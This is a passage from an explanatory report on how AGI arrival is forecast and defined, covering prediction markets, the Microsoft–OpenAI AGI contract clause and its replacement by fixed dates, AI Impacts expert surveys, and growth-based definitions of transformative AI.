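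Traders in these markets have to forecast what a company will choose to say, so people with very different views of AI can agree on the price. Suppose one trader thinks OpenAI has a 20% chance of having AGI by the deadline. She expects it to announce this in 40% of those cases, and to exaggerate and announce AGI anyway in 5% of the others. Her estimate for Yes is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 12%. Another trader thinks AGI is 80% likely but expects OpenAI to be cautious, announcing it in only 15% of those cases and never falsely. His estimate is 0.8 × 0.15, which is also 12%.

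The traders would learn little from a No. After a year without an announcement, the first trader should lower her probability that OpenAI has AGI from 20% to about 14%, and the second should lower his from 80% to about 77%. They would learn more from a Yes, which would raise her probability to about 67% and his to 100%, since he assumed that the company never exaggerates. But how much they learn from a Yes depends on how honest they expect the company's managers to be, not on their assessment of its models.

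A company's reasons for claiming AGI can change even if its technology doesn't. If OpenAI were preparing to go public, its executives might want to tell investors that it had built AGI. Its lawyers would probably want the claim left out of the offering documents, because US law allows investors to sue over false statements in a share offering. Either group could change the probability of an announcement by several percentage points. A company may also avoid the claim because it would attract regulators, or make it because a rival just has. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it that way.

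The design is also vulnerable to insiders, because a few people at OpenAI can decide what the next press release says, and any of them could make the market resolve Yes, whereas nobody there can decide whether a robot finishes a model car. Kalshi's rules for the market on all companies forbid trading by anyone who holds material nonpublic information. The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on such sites, where wagers on a single OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million in a week. The AGI markets are too small for an insider to earn much from them, but for the same reason few outsiders have a strong incentive to correct a bad price.

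Brockman's answer to the reporter points to one incentive that had already changed. Under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, declaring AGI would have had contractual consequences, so OpenAI could not use the word as casually as it could by September 2026. Once those consequences were gone, OpenAI could announce AGI more easily, and traders had a reason to pay more for Yes even if AI had made no progress.

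## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The contractual trigger that Brockman said was gone had been in OpenAI's partnership agreement with Microsoft. Under the terms in force from 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI had AGI. The contract in effect contained an event-style question, and the answer was worth billions of dollars to each company.

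### What a declaration was worth

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied computing power in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit whose mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and it did not want to sell AGI to an investor. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, OpenAI insisted that exclusive rights to the technology would return to it once AGI existed. Microsoft probably found this easy to accept, since AGI seemed remote.

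Later agreements made more money depend on when AGI was declared. By early 2026 OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and those payments would stop at AGI. If OpenAI's annual revenue were $40 billion, declaring AGI one year earlier would save it $8 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it might recover about $2.2 billion through the value of its shares, leaving it about $5.8 billion worse off.

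OpenAI had reasons to be careful too. It depended on Microsoft for computing power, and a doubtful declaration of AGI would probably have ended in court. But the clause gave OpenAI leverage even if the company never used it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

### A definition without numbers

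The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. A short news item, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, reports that the 36-page agreement defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". VentureBeat reported in 2023 that OpenAI had said that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses would not cover an AGI system.

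The word "most" is ambiguous because work can be measured in different ways. Suppose work at a computer makes up 40% of working hours but 55% of wages, and an AI does all of it better than people but can do no physical work. The AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. Reuters also raises the question of whether anyone can measure such performance before companies have put the system to use, especially if laws or ethical concerns slow them down. The definition seems to concern capability, but the best evidence would come from deployment, perhaps years after the AI became capable.

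Because so much was left to judgment, it mattered that OpenAI's own board would have decided whether the organization could stop sharing its most valuable technology with Microsoft. Even directors with no money at stake had a reason to want that, so Microsoft had little reason to trust the board's finding that AGI had arrived, however sincere. The creator of the Manifold market on weak AGI had the same conflict of interest on a tiny scale, because he traded in a market he was going to settle.

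### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement that tied AGI to profit. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the report, which said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. OpenAI had capped those investors' profits, and the maximum came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system would have to meet both conditions.

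The evidence that the 2023 agreement defined AGI by a figure near $100 billion is fairly good but indirect. The Information relied on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, and nobody has published the agreement. The 2019 contract can't confirm or refute a test that the companies added four years later. GeekWire reports that, during testimony, a lawyer for Musk brought up a January 2023 Microsoft memo projecting a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment. The memo makes a figure near $100 billion plausible as the investors' maximum return, but it doesn't show whether the companies used that figure to define AGI.

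The word "ability" makes the profit test ambiguous, even though accountants measure profits every year and question writers recommend measurable criteria. If OpenAI actually had to earn the money, AGI was many years away by definition, because the company was losing money and did not expect an annual profit before 2029. If a convincing projection was enough, OpenAI could have argued much sooner that it had reached AGI. The looser reading would help explain why Microsoft was still worried in 2025 about an early declaration, which would be odd if OpenAI first had to earn $100 billion.

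Profit is also a poor measure of what AI can do. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024 without having what most people would call AGI. A company that did have AGI might earn much less if rivals had it too and competed on price. The test made more sense as a way of dividing money, because investors would lose their claim on the technology only after they had received everything they had been promised.

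### A panel to check the declaration

On October 28, 2025, as part of the restructuring that turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, the companies changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified such a declaration.

The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer end the payments on its own. But as TechRadar pointed out, the companies disclosed little about it. The announcement has one sentence on the panel's role and nothing on who would appoint its members, what evidence they would see, how long they could take or what definition they would apply. If they applied the charter's definition, their independence would not have helped them choose between hours and wages, so experts who agreed on everything a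 system could do might still have split on whether it was AGI. If they applied the reported profit test, they would have needed expertise in accounting more than in AI. The restructuring also replaced the old caps on investors' returns with ordinary shares, so it is unclear what a test based on those caps could still have meant.

The panel could also act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI but kept quiet, for instance to avoid attention from regulators, nothing in the announced terms would have let Microsoft or the panel start the process.

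The heads of the two companies had very different ideas of AGI, which would probably have made the panel's job harder. Reuters reports that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much. Earlier that year, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had dismissed such claims as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the real measure. The Decoder reports that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also planned to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and to define what that meant when the time came.

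Neither company seems to have treated Altman's podcast remark as a declaration. On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that the partnership had not changed. The companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but they did not give the definition. An investor who read the statement together with the October announcement would have learned that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft depended on an event, but not how to recognize it.

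The October agreement made it matter less whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft would keep its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first, so they would expire even if nobody could agree on whether it had arrived. The companies also set thresholds of computing power, which engineers can measure, for any AGI that Microsoft might develop using OpenAI's technology before a declaration.

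### Dates in place of the event

On April 27, 2026, the companies amended the agreement again. The table compares the announced terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
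| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's interface for software developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, except for US national security customers | On any cloud |

The announcement by Microsoft (2026) does not mention AGI. It describes OpenAI's payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison inferred from this that the clause was no longer in effect. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) calls the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause. Brockman's remark in September that the term "AGI" no longer had a contractual trigger makes Willison's inference nearly certain, at least for the most important contract terms.

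According to The Information's reporting, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause of the change was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach the existing contract. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the companies dropped the clause because they had tried and failed to define AGI. Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes themselves. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so Microsoft was mostly approving what was already happening. Still, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a payment that might end on the vote of an unnamed panel is hard to explain to investors. Microsoft listed "greater predictability" among the benefits.

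A fixed date needs no judge or definition of AGI, since nobody will dispute whether 2030 has ended. The cap on the payments makes their actual end a little less certain. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* puts the cap at $38 billion, which corresponds to $190 billion of OpenAI revenue at a rate of 20%. In *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), PitchBook expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028, two years before the date in the contract. When the payments end therefore still depends on how fast OpenAI's sales grow. If a breakthrough doubled its revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap sooner but would not pay more in total.

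The companies gave up any direct link between these terms and the technology. If OpenAI builds a system in 2027 that can do most jobs, Microsoft will keep its license to that system through 2032 and collect its share of the revenue until payments reach the cap or the end date arrives. The same terms apply if progress stops. The 2019 clause was supposed to keep AGI out of an investor's hands, which fixed dates can't do. But OpenAI had already given up that protection for models and products in October 2025, when it licensed its post-AGI models to Microsoft.

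With the clause gone, OpenAI could announce AGI without risking a dispute with Microsoft, but an announcement no longer saved it any money either.

Reuters, again citing The Information, reports that a large contribution from Amazon to OpenAI's recent funding round could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. Anyone can verify a stock market listing, so if that came first, nobody would have to decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer signing deals that end when AGI arrives, because AGI was a "near-term thing".

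### Other ways to repair the question

Writers of forecasting questions have tried some of the same fixes. When people distrust a judge who has a stake in the answer, outsiders can decide instead. Metaculus does this with its Resolution Councils, and Barnett did it in part by adding two experts to his committee. Outsiders can correct for bias and settle borderline cases, but they still have to work with any terms the question leaves undefined.

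The more common solution is a concrete trigger, and Reuters gives examples from other industries. Insurers sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified kind of disaster occurs. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years disputing what the bond covered. Such bonds have since moved toward triggers like the wind speed at a particular place. This prevents arguments, but a storm can do great damage while the wind at that place stays below the threshold. Anthony and Barnett accepted the same kind of mismatch when they chose an Atari game and a model car.

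Drug companies often make part of the price of a takeover depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date. This works because the agency reviews the drug anyway and the company needs its approval to sell it. No regulator certifies AGI, and a panel that two companies set up to settle their own contract would not have had a regulator's standing. A test score would have had another weakness as a trigger, because OpenAI decides how to train its models and would have had a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to train them for that test.

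Replacing the arrival of AGI with a date solved the companies' problem because they could agree on when the payments would end without learning anything about AI. A forecasting question can't be fixed this way, because forecasters would learn nothing about AI from a question about the date alone. The question's writer can instead set a date and ask for a measurement, such as how much of OpenAI's revenue in 2030 will come from AI systems that work without supervision. The terms of that question still need careful definition, but nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived.

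## Expert surveys that ask about tasks and about jobs

Researchers can survey experts about when AI will match people without anyone later having to decide whether it has. The best-known such survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 answers gave an even chance that machines will be able to do every task better than people by 2047, and the same chance for every job by 2116.

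### Who answered, and what they read

AI Impacts sent its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) to researchers who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, five conferences and a journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts offered each participant $50 because a small trial had shown that payment brought in more responses. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. That makes it unlikely that people with a cause dominated the sample, but most respondents had probably given the date little thought before the survey.

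*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post, explains that AI Impacts asked some respondents about tasks and others about jobs. The 1,714 people in the tasks group forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 774 in the jobs group forecast "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work such as jury service, where being human matters in itself. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so they concern capability, not deployment.

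Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the years in which the average curve reached 50%. The number of responses for 2016 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | Responses | Every task | Every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
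| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the forecast date for jobs moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that interval. The 2023 survey also included researchers from four more venues, but those from the original two gave much the same answers as the full sample.

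The gap between the two dates is odd because jobs consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job too, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. In all three surveys, the date for jobs was more than sixty years later. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

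AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. Half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a year for each. The other half saw three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. In the tasks group, the forecast reached 50% after 17 years (2040) among people who gave years and after 34 years (2057) among people who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 weights both forms equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

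The raw survey answers conflict. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked instead for the probability 20 years ahead gave a median answer of 30%. For jobs, the median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years, while the median probability for 50 years ahead was only 10%.

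The two forms probably don't capture doubters' views equally well. Someone who thinks full automation will never happen can enter 0% for every date, but can't truthfully name a year by which it has a 90% chance of happening. Some people typed "never" or "infinity", which the analysts replaced with 100 million years. Others may have entered a year they didn't believe in.

### Why the date for jobs is so late

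One possibility is that the jobs group added the time that firms would need to adopt the technology, despite the instruction. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest this in an earlier version of the paper, based on their experience testing the questions. Even specialists such as Sarma and colleagues describe the estimate for full automation as requiring economic deployment, which the question's wording rules out. The name "full automation of labor" adds to the confusion because it sounds like a change that has happened in the economy.

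Anyone who considers adoption has reason to give a very late date. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* covers a 2026 survey in which economists assumed rapid AI progress but still expected 55% of American adults to be in the labor force in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. But adoption would have to be far slower than it was for electric power to explain a gap of almost seven decades between forecasts about tasks and forecasts about jobs.

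Respondents may also think of a job as more than its tasks. A nurse gives injections and fills in charts, but also notices which patient needs attention first and takes the blame for mistakes. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), defined "tasks" more precisely by using those in O\*NET, a database of American occupations. It asked when machines could do more than 90% of them better than the median worker. This makes the question easier to check, but it leaves out whatever the database doesn't list.

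The 2024 version of the paper suggests that people might picture physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks. The survey has some evidence against this. AI Impacts asked the jobs group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. If respondents had seen manual skill as the main obstacle, plumbers and electricians should have ranked higher. Some of these AI researchers may have named their own job.

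Asking the jobs group to name one of the hardest occupations to automate probably did more to delay their date for full automation than any of the occupations they named. Before forecasting full automation, they forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then gave a date for the hard occupation they had named. A consistent person could hardly say after that that all occupations would become automatable sooner. As with Barnett's model car, the date depends on the slowest item, and AI Impacts had just made everyone in the jobs group think of a slow one.

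The tasks group had no such exercise, and their answers suggest that they overlooked hard tasks. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents put a 50% chance on AI being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. That is three years later than the tasks group's 50% date for machines being able to do every task. A direct test would be to have the tasks group name the hardest task they can think of before they answer, but AI Impacts doesn't report having tried this.

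Only the tasks group also read an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so someone who expects a war to halt research would give a later date for jobs. But in Adamczewski's account of the averaged curves, the probability for jobs reaches 20% in 2051, four years after the probability for tasks reaches 50%. Disruption could explain that whole gap only if respondents thought it at least 60% likely (1 − 0.2 / 0.5) that some disaster would prevent full automation that would otherwise have been possible by 2051.

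Inexperience at forecasting would not by itself make AI researchers give a later date for jobs than for tasks every time. They don't forecast for a living, which may be why their answers depend so much on the wording. Todd scored superforecasters and found that they had done no better on AI. Among the groups he scored, mainly the leaders of AI companies expected too much, and only slightly.

The researchers' forecast for tasks also fits better than their forecast for jobs with what they say about their own work. AI Impacts asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years forecast for all tasks than to the 93 years for all jobs, although both forecasts depend on the slowest area rather than the median one.

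### Which date becomes the headline

Adamczewski found that people report the date for tasks far more often than the date for jobs, even though the paper gives them equal prominence. He combines the two questions and takes the median of the individual curves, whereas AI Impacts took the mean. His combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047 for tasks, 2073 for the two questions combined, or 2116 for jobs.

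Whether 2073 is a better estimate depends on why the answers differ. If both groups were forecasting the same event and the wording pushed their answers in different directions, it makes sense to combine them. If the jobs group was forecasting adoption, 2073 is not an estimate for either event. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in combining the questions and very low confidence that the median improves on the mean. He recommends quoting a range of years.

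Respondents were also divided about jobs. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster who put the probability of full automation near zero and another who put it near 100%. The average of 50% around 2116 therefore reflects disagreement, and few respondents seem to have had that date in mind. The answers about tasks show no such split, as one would expect if people agreed more closely on what that question meant.

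### Surveys since 2023

Researchers gave the 2023 answers before most of the progress described in this report. They estimated that a Millennium Prize problem would take 27 years, until 2050, but OpenAI disclosed a solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Researchers would very probably give earlier dates today, though nobody seems to have published a comparable survey showing how much earlier.

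AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the series, answered a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, by saying that the results "should be out soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one, and the 2024 results do not appear to have come out since.

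Other recent surveys of researchers have mostly asked different questions. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers in March 2025, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who expects a new method to produce AGI by 2030 could give the same answer, although the result is often read as a forecast of a late date. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much a method can change before it stops being a "current approach". In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could hold that view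 about what should happen whatever date they expect AGI to arrive.

The closest thing to an updated date is 2050, from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes a target that looks easier than the one in AI Impacts' tasks question, since it leaves out physical work and requires only 90% of the tasks in each occupation, yet the panel's date is three years later than AI Impacts'. The people and the question both differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether expert opinion has moved.

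### Answers that nobody has to settle

AI Impacts' respondents will never find out whether they were right. The group offered them $50 regardless of how carefully they chose a date, and no administrator will have to decide whether machines can do "every task". The definition doesn't list the tasks or say which human workers to compare the machines with. Users of a forecasting platform would have argued over these gaps, because their scores or money would depend on the ruling. Survey respondents can each interpret the definition privately, and thousands can interpret it differently without anyone noticing. The disagreement over full automation came to light only because AI Impacts asked about nearly the same event twice.

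Survey respondents have no money tied up until 2047, so their answers contain no discount for waiting. They also don't have to guess whether anyone will run a test or how a judge will rule on it. A survey can therefore ask what the best laboratory could build if it chose to, which would be very hard to settle on Metaculus or Kalshi.

The drawback is that even the more specific questions never close. AI Impacts kept the tasks from its 2016 survey, including transcribing speech, in later surveys whether or not it thought AI could already do them. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, 15 had moved to later dates by 2022 and 2023. On a forecasting platform, the question about a task would have resolved once AI had mastered it, and every forecaster would have received a score. In the survey, one researcher could predict that AI would master a task in several years while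 another thought it already had.

People's accuracy on short-term questions has so far given little indication of whose arrival date to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025, and the slight lead of those with later dates was not statistically significant.

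Forecasters who bet on their answers would lose something if they were wrong. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a LessWrong post, offers a bet to people who expect AI much sooner than the median expert does. Anyone who accepts will first have to agree with the poster on what would count as winning, which the survey's respondents did not have to do.

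## Questions that wait for economic growth or widespread use

Some forecasters have proposed defining the arrival of AGI by its effects on economic output and employment. Governments already publish statistics on both, so people who disagree about the forecast can settle it with data they both trust, without having to test an AI system or interpret a press release.

AI defined by its effects is usually called transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Ajeya Cotra later put a number on this, and the Metaculus user nostramus quotes it in a question about whether AGI will arrive before or after world output grows by 25% in a year. World economic growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, a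 tenfold acceleration. Output now grows 2% to 3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would mean growth of 20% to 30%, enough to more than double the world economy in four years.

Under Cotra's definition, the software has to cause this growth on the assumption that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. The definition therefore concerns what AI could do, and someone would have to estimate how fast the economy would grow if every firm had already adopted it. Growth questions on forecasting platforms generally leave the assumption out, so published statistics can settle them, but only after adoption has happened.

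They also require much faster growth than occurred during the event they are modeled on. The acceleration that Cotra describes took about 150 years. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AGI is not a milestone* that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year, so a question requiring 30% growth would have resolved No throughout that period.

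### Thirty percent in one year

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews about a dozen arguments for and against extreme growth. It counts growth as explosive if inflation-adjusted world output in a year exceeds 130% of its maximum in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier maximum excludes recoveries. If a war cut output from 100 to 75 and it returned to 100 the next year, the economy would have grown by 33% without producing more than before. The paper put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

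Barnett, who wrote Metaculus's question on general AI, used the same 130% rule for a series of Manifold markets on whether the world economy will grow by more than 30% in a single year, each with a different deadline. The table shows 2025 forecasts for three of these markets and for some related questions.

| Event | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| World output 30% above any earlier year | Before 2027 | 3% |
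| World output 30% above any earlier year | Before 2035 | 25% |
| World output 30% above any earlier year | Before 2043 | 45% |
| World output grows tenfold | Within ten years, to 2035 | 10% |
| US output grows by more than 8.7% in a year | Before 2030 | 24% |
| World output grows by at least 30% in a year | Within 15 years of human-level AI | 60% |

The last forecast is from the Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, which had 168 forecasters. The others are from Manifold markets with 15 to 44 traders each, so their prices are rough.

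Some of these questions contain mistakes even though their thresholds are plain numbers. The market *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?* resolves No if output fails to double, or if it fails to grow tenfold. The first condition is redundant, and a hurried reader could take it to mean that doubling is enough. *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high* gives the record as 8.7%, set in 1950, but the American economy grew about twice as fast in 1941 and 1942 as it mobilized for war. Because the criteria use the 8.7% figure, a year of 9% growth would resolve the question Yes without setting a record.

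Other questions ask how long after AGI the growth will come. On Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), 63 people gave a median of 4.2 years between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in any earlier year. They put a 25% chance on that growth coming at least a year and a half *before* AGI. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI* (2024) asks for the world's growth rate at that point. The 32 people who answered gave a median of 9.5% and only about a 25% chance of more than 23%. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because if a year of 25% growth is as likely as not by 4.2 years after AGI, growth in the fifth year should usually be far above 9.5%. Different people answered the two questions, and some may have expected a short burst of growth or read "average annual" growth as an average over all five years.

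Nobody can score either question until Metaculus has a date for AGI, so both have the same problems as the questions discussed earlier. The first is scheduled to resolve in 2200.

### Why output responds late

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several predictions of AI's effect on growth against a historical trend of 2.07% a year. The most cautious adds 0.12 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. In the most extreme, from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, annual growth reaches 30% by the end of this decade. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly capable systems increase measured output, which can take a long time.

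First, firms have to reorganize. If a company with 100 employees assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, its output may fall by 5% that year. Their work is valuable, but the accounts record little of it as investment. When the new methods start to work, output rises and productivity looks better than it is, because the accounts left out most of the earlier investment. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) credits the idea to Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, who argued that technologies with many uses can need large unmeasured investments before any gains appear.

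Tasks that AI doesn't improve also limit the gains from those it does. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, and $30 of that pays for a task that AI makes almost free. The other $70 pays for work that does not change, such as construction or nursing. The product now costs about $70, so the same spending can buy about 43% more of it (100/70 ≈ 1.43). Output rises by that much if the people who did the automated task can move to the unchanged work.

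If this happened across the whole economy over ten years, it would add about 3.6% a year. With ordinary growth of 2.5%, the total would be about 6.2%, slightly below the modern record of 6.6%, set in 1964, that is listed in the Manifold market on tenfold growth. A decade at that pace would be extraordinary, but every question with a 30% threshold would still resolve No. Growth could reach 30% in a single year only if the change spread through the whole economy in about eighteen months.

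Better AI would add little output in this example. If AI does the task at a tenth of the old cost, the product costs $73 and output rises by 37%. At a hundredth of the old cost, output rises by 42%. For output to keep growing by 30% a year after that, the cost of the remaining work would have to fall by 23% every year. The example assumes that producers need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. If they can substitute more of the cheap work for the expensive kind, for instance by replacing some clinic visits with AI advice at home, the gain is larger.

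Some gains from AI may never appear in GDP. A person who used to pay a translator $200 and now uses a free chatbot is no worse off, but measured spending falls by $200 unless she spends the money on something else. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the internet barely affected GDP growth. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was a remarkable achievement but added almost nothing to GDP.

Finally, governments publish a first estimate of growth after the year has ended and revise it, sometimes for years, as tax records and fuller surveys come in. A revision of half a percentage point would not matter to a 30% threshold, but it could reverse the ruling on the American question if the first estimate were 8.5%. The writer of that question has to say which estimate counts.

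### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think these delays are usual for a powerful technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) classes AI with electricity and the internet, which it also calls "normal" despite their enormous effects. It separates invention, the creation of a new method or model, from innovation, which turns it into a useful product, and from diffusion, the product's widespread adoption. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool built on it (innovation), and law firms adopting that tool in large numbers (diffusion). In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, AI companies can greatly speed up invention without speeding up diffusion, because firms still have to retrain people and change how they work, and governments have to settle the rules.

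Their essay on milestones applies this to AGI by comparing it with the atomic bomb, which was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt an explosion and its effects were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither property. Even if a company had good reason to declare AGI, the declaration would not immediately change what businesses or governments should do.

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor consider OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They find it potentially very useful because it concerns impact, but argue that it describes the state of the world, not a property of an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which no laboratory test can determine. They conclude that definitions based on impact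 can't help anyone anticipate what AI's spread will lead to, and that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect.

This argument dates from the spring of 2025, after OpenAI released o3, and some of its supporting details are out of date. For instance, nobody had then released a useful AI agent for booking travel, whereas GPT-6 Astra can operate ordinary software. That weakens the claim about how far models were from useful products. It weakens the claim about diffusion less, because a firm can have a capable agent for years before it changes how its staff work.

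### The case for shorter delays

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their claim that they are not understating AI's impact. The economic version of this objection is that AI, unlike earlier technologies such as the electric motor, might help with its own adoption. A capable AI system might write the software that connects it to a firm's records, train the staff and draft the application to a regulator.

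AI could also reduce the cost of the tasks that limit output. In the example above, output stops rising because the $70 of other work never gets cheaper. If AI systems did most research, they might find ways to automate that work too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers the limiting case, in which machines can do every economically valuable task. Output could then grow as fast as computing power accumulates, which the paper puts at 20% to 30% a year. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether any important work remains that machines can't do cheaply. According to a 2026 analysis by Tom Davidson, cited in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, automating AI research produces explosive growth only under demanding conditions.

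Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI may improve itself without an obvious limit, that this could cause some sudden effects even if diffusion stays slow, and that governments need early warning of it. They add that either AGI or such self-improvement could exist without the other. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would be the earliest sign that those who expect rapid change are right, well before any sign in GDP. The next signs to look for would be in adoption and employment.

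### Who uses AI, and for how much

The Banque de France, the French central bank, surveyed about 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees between February 25 and April 3, 2026. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The share was 64% among firms with 20 to 49 employees and 83% among those with at least 1,000. Adoption reached this level less than three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, which is good evidence that software can spread much faster than electric power did.

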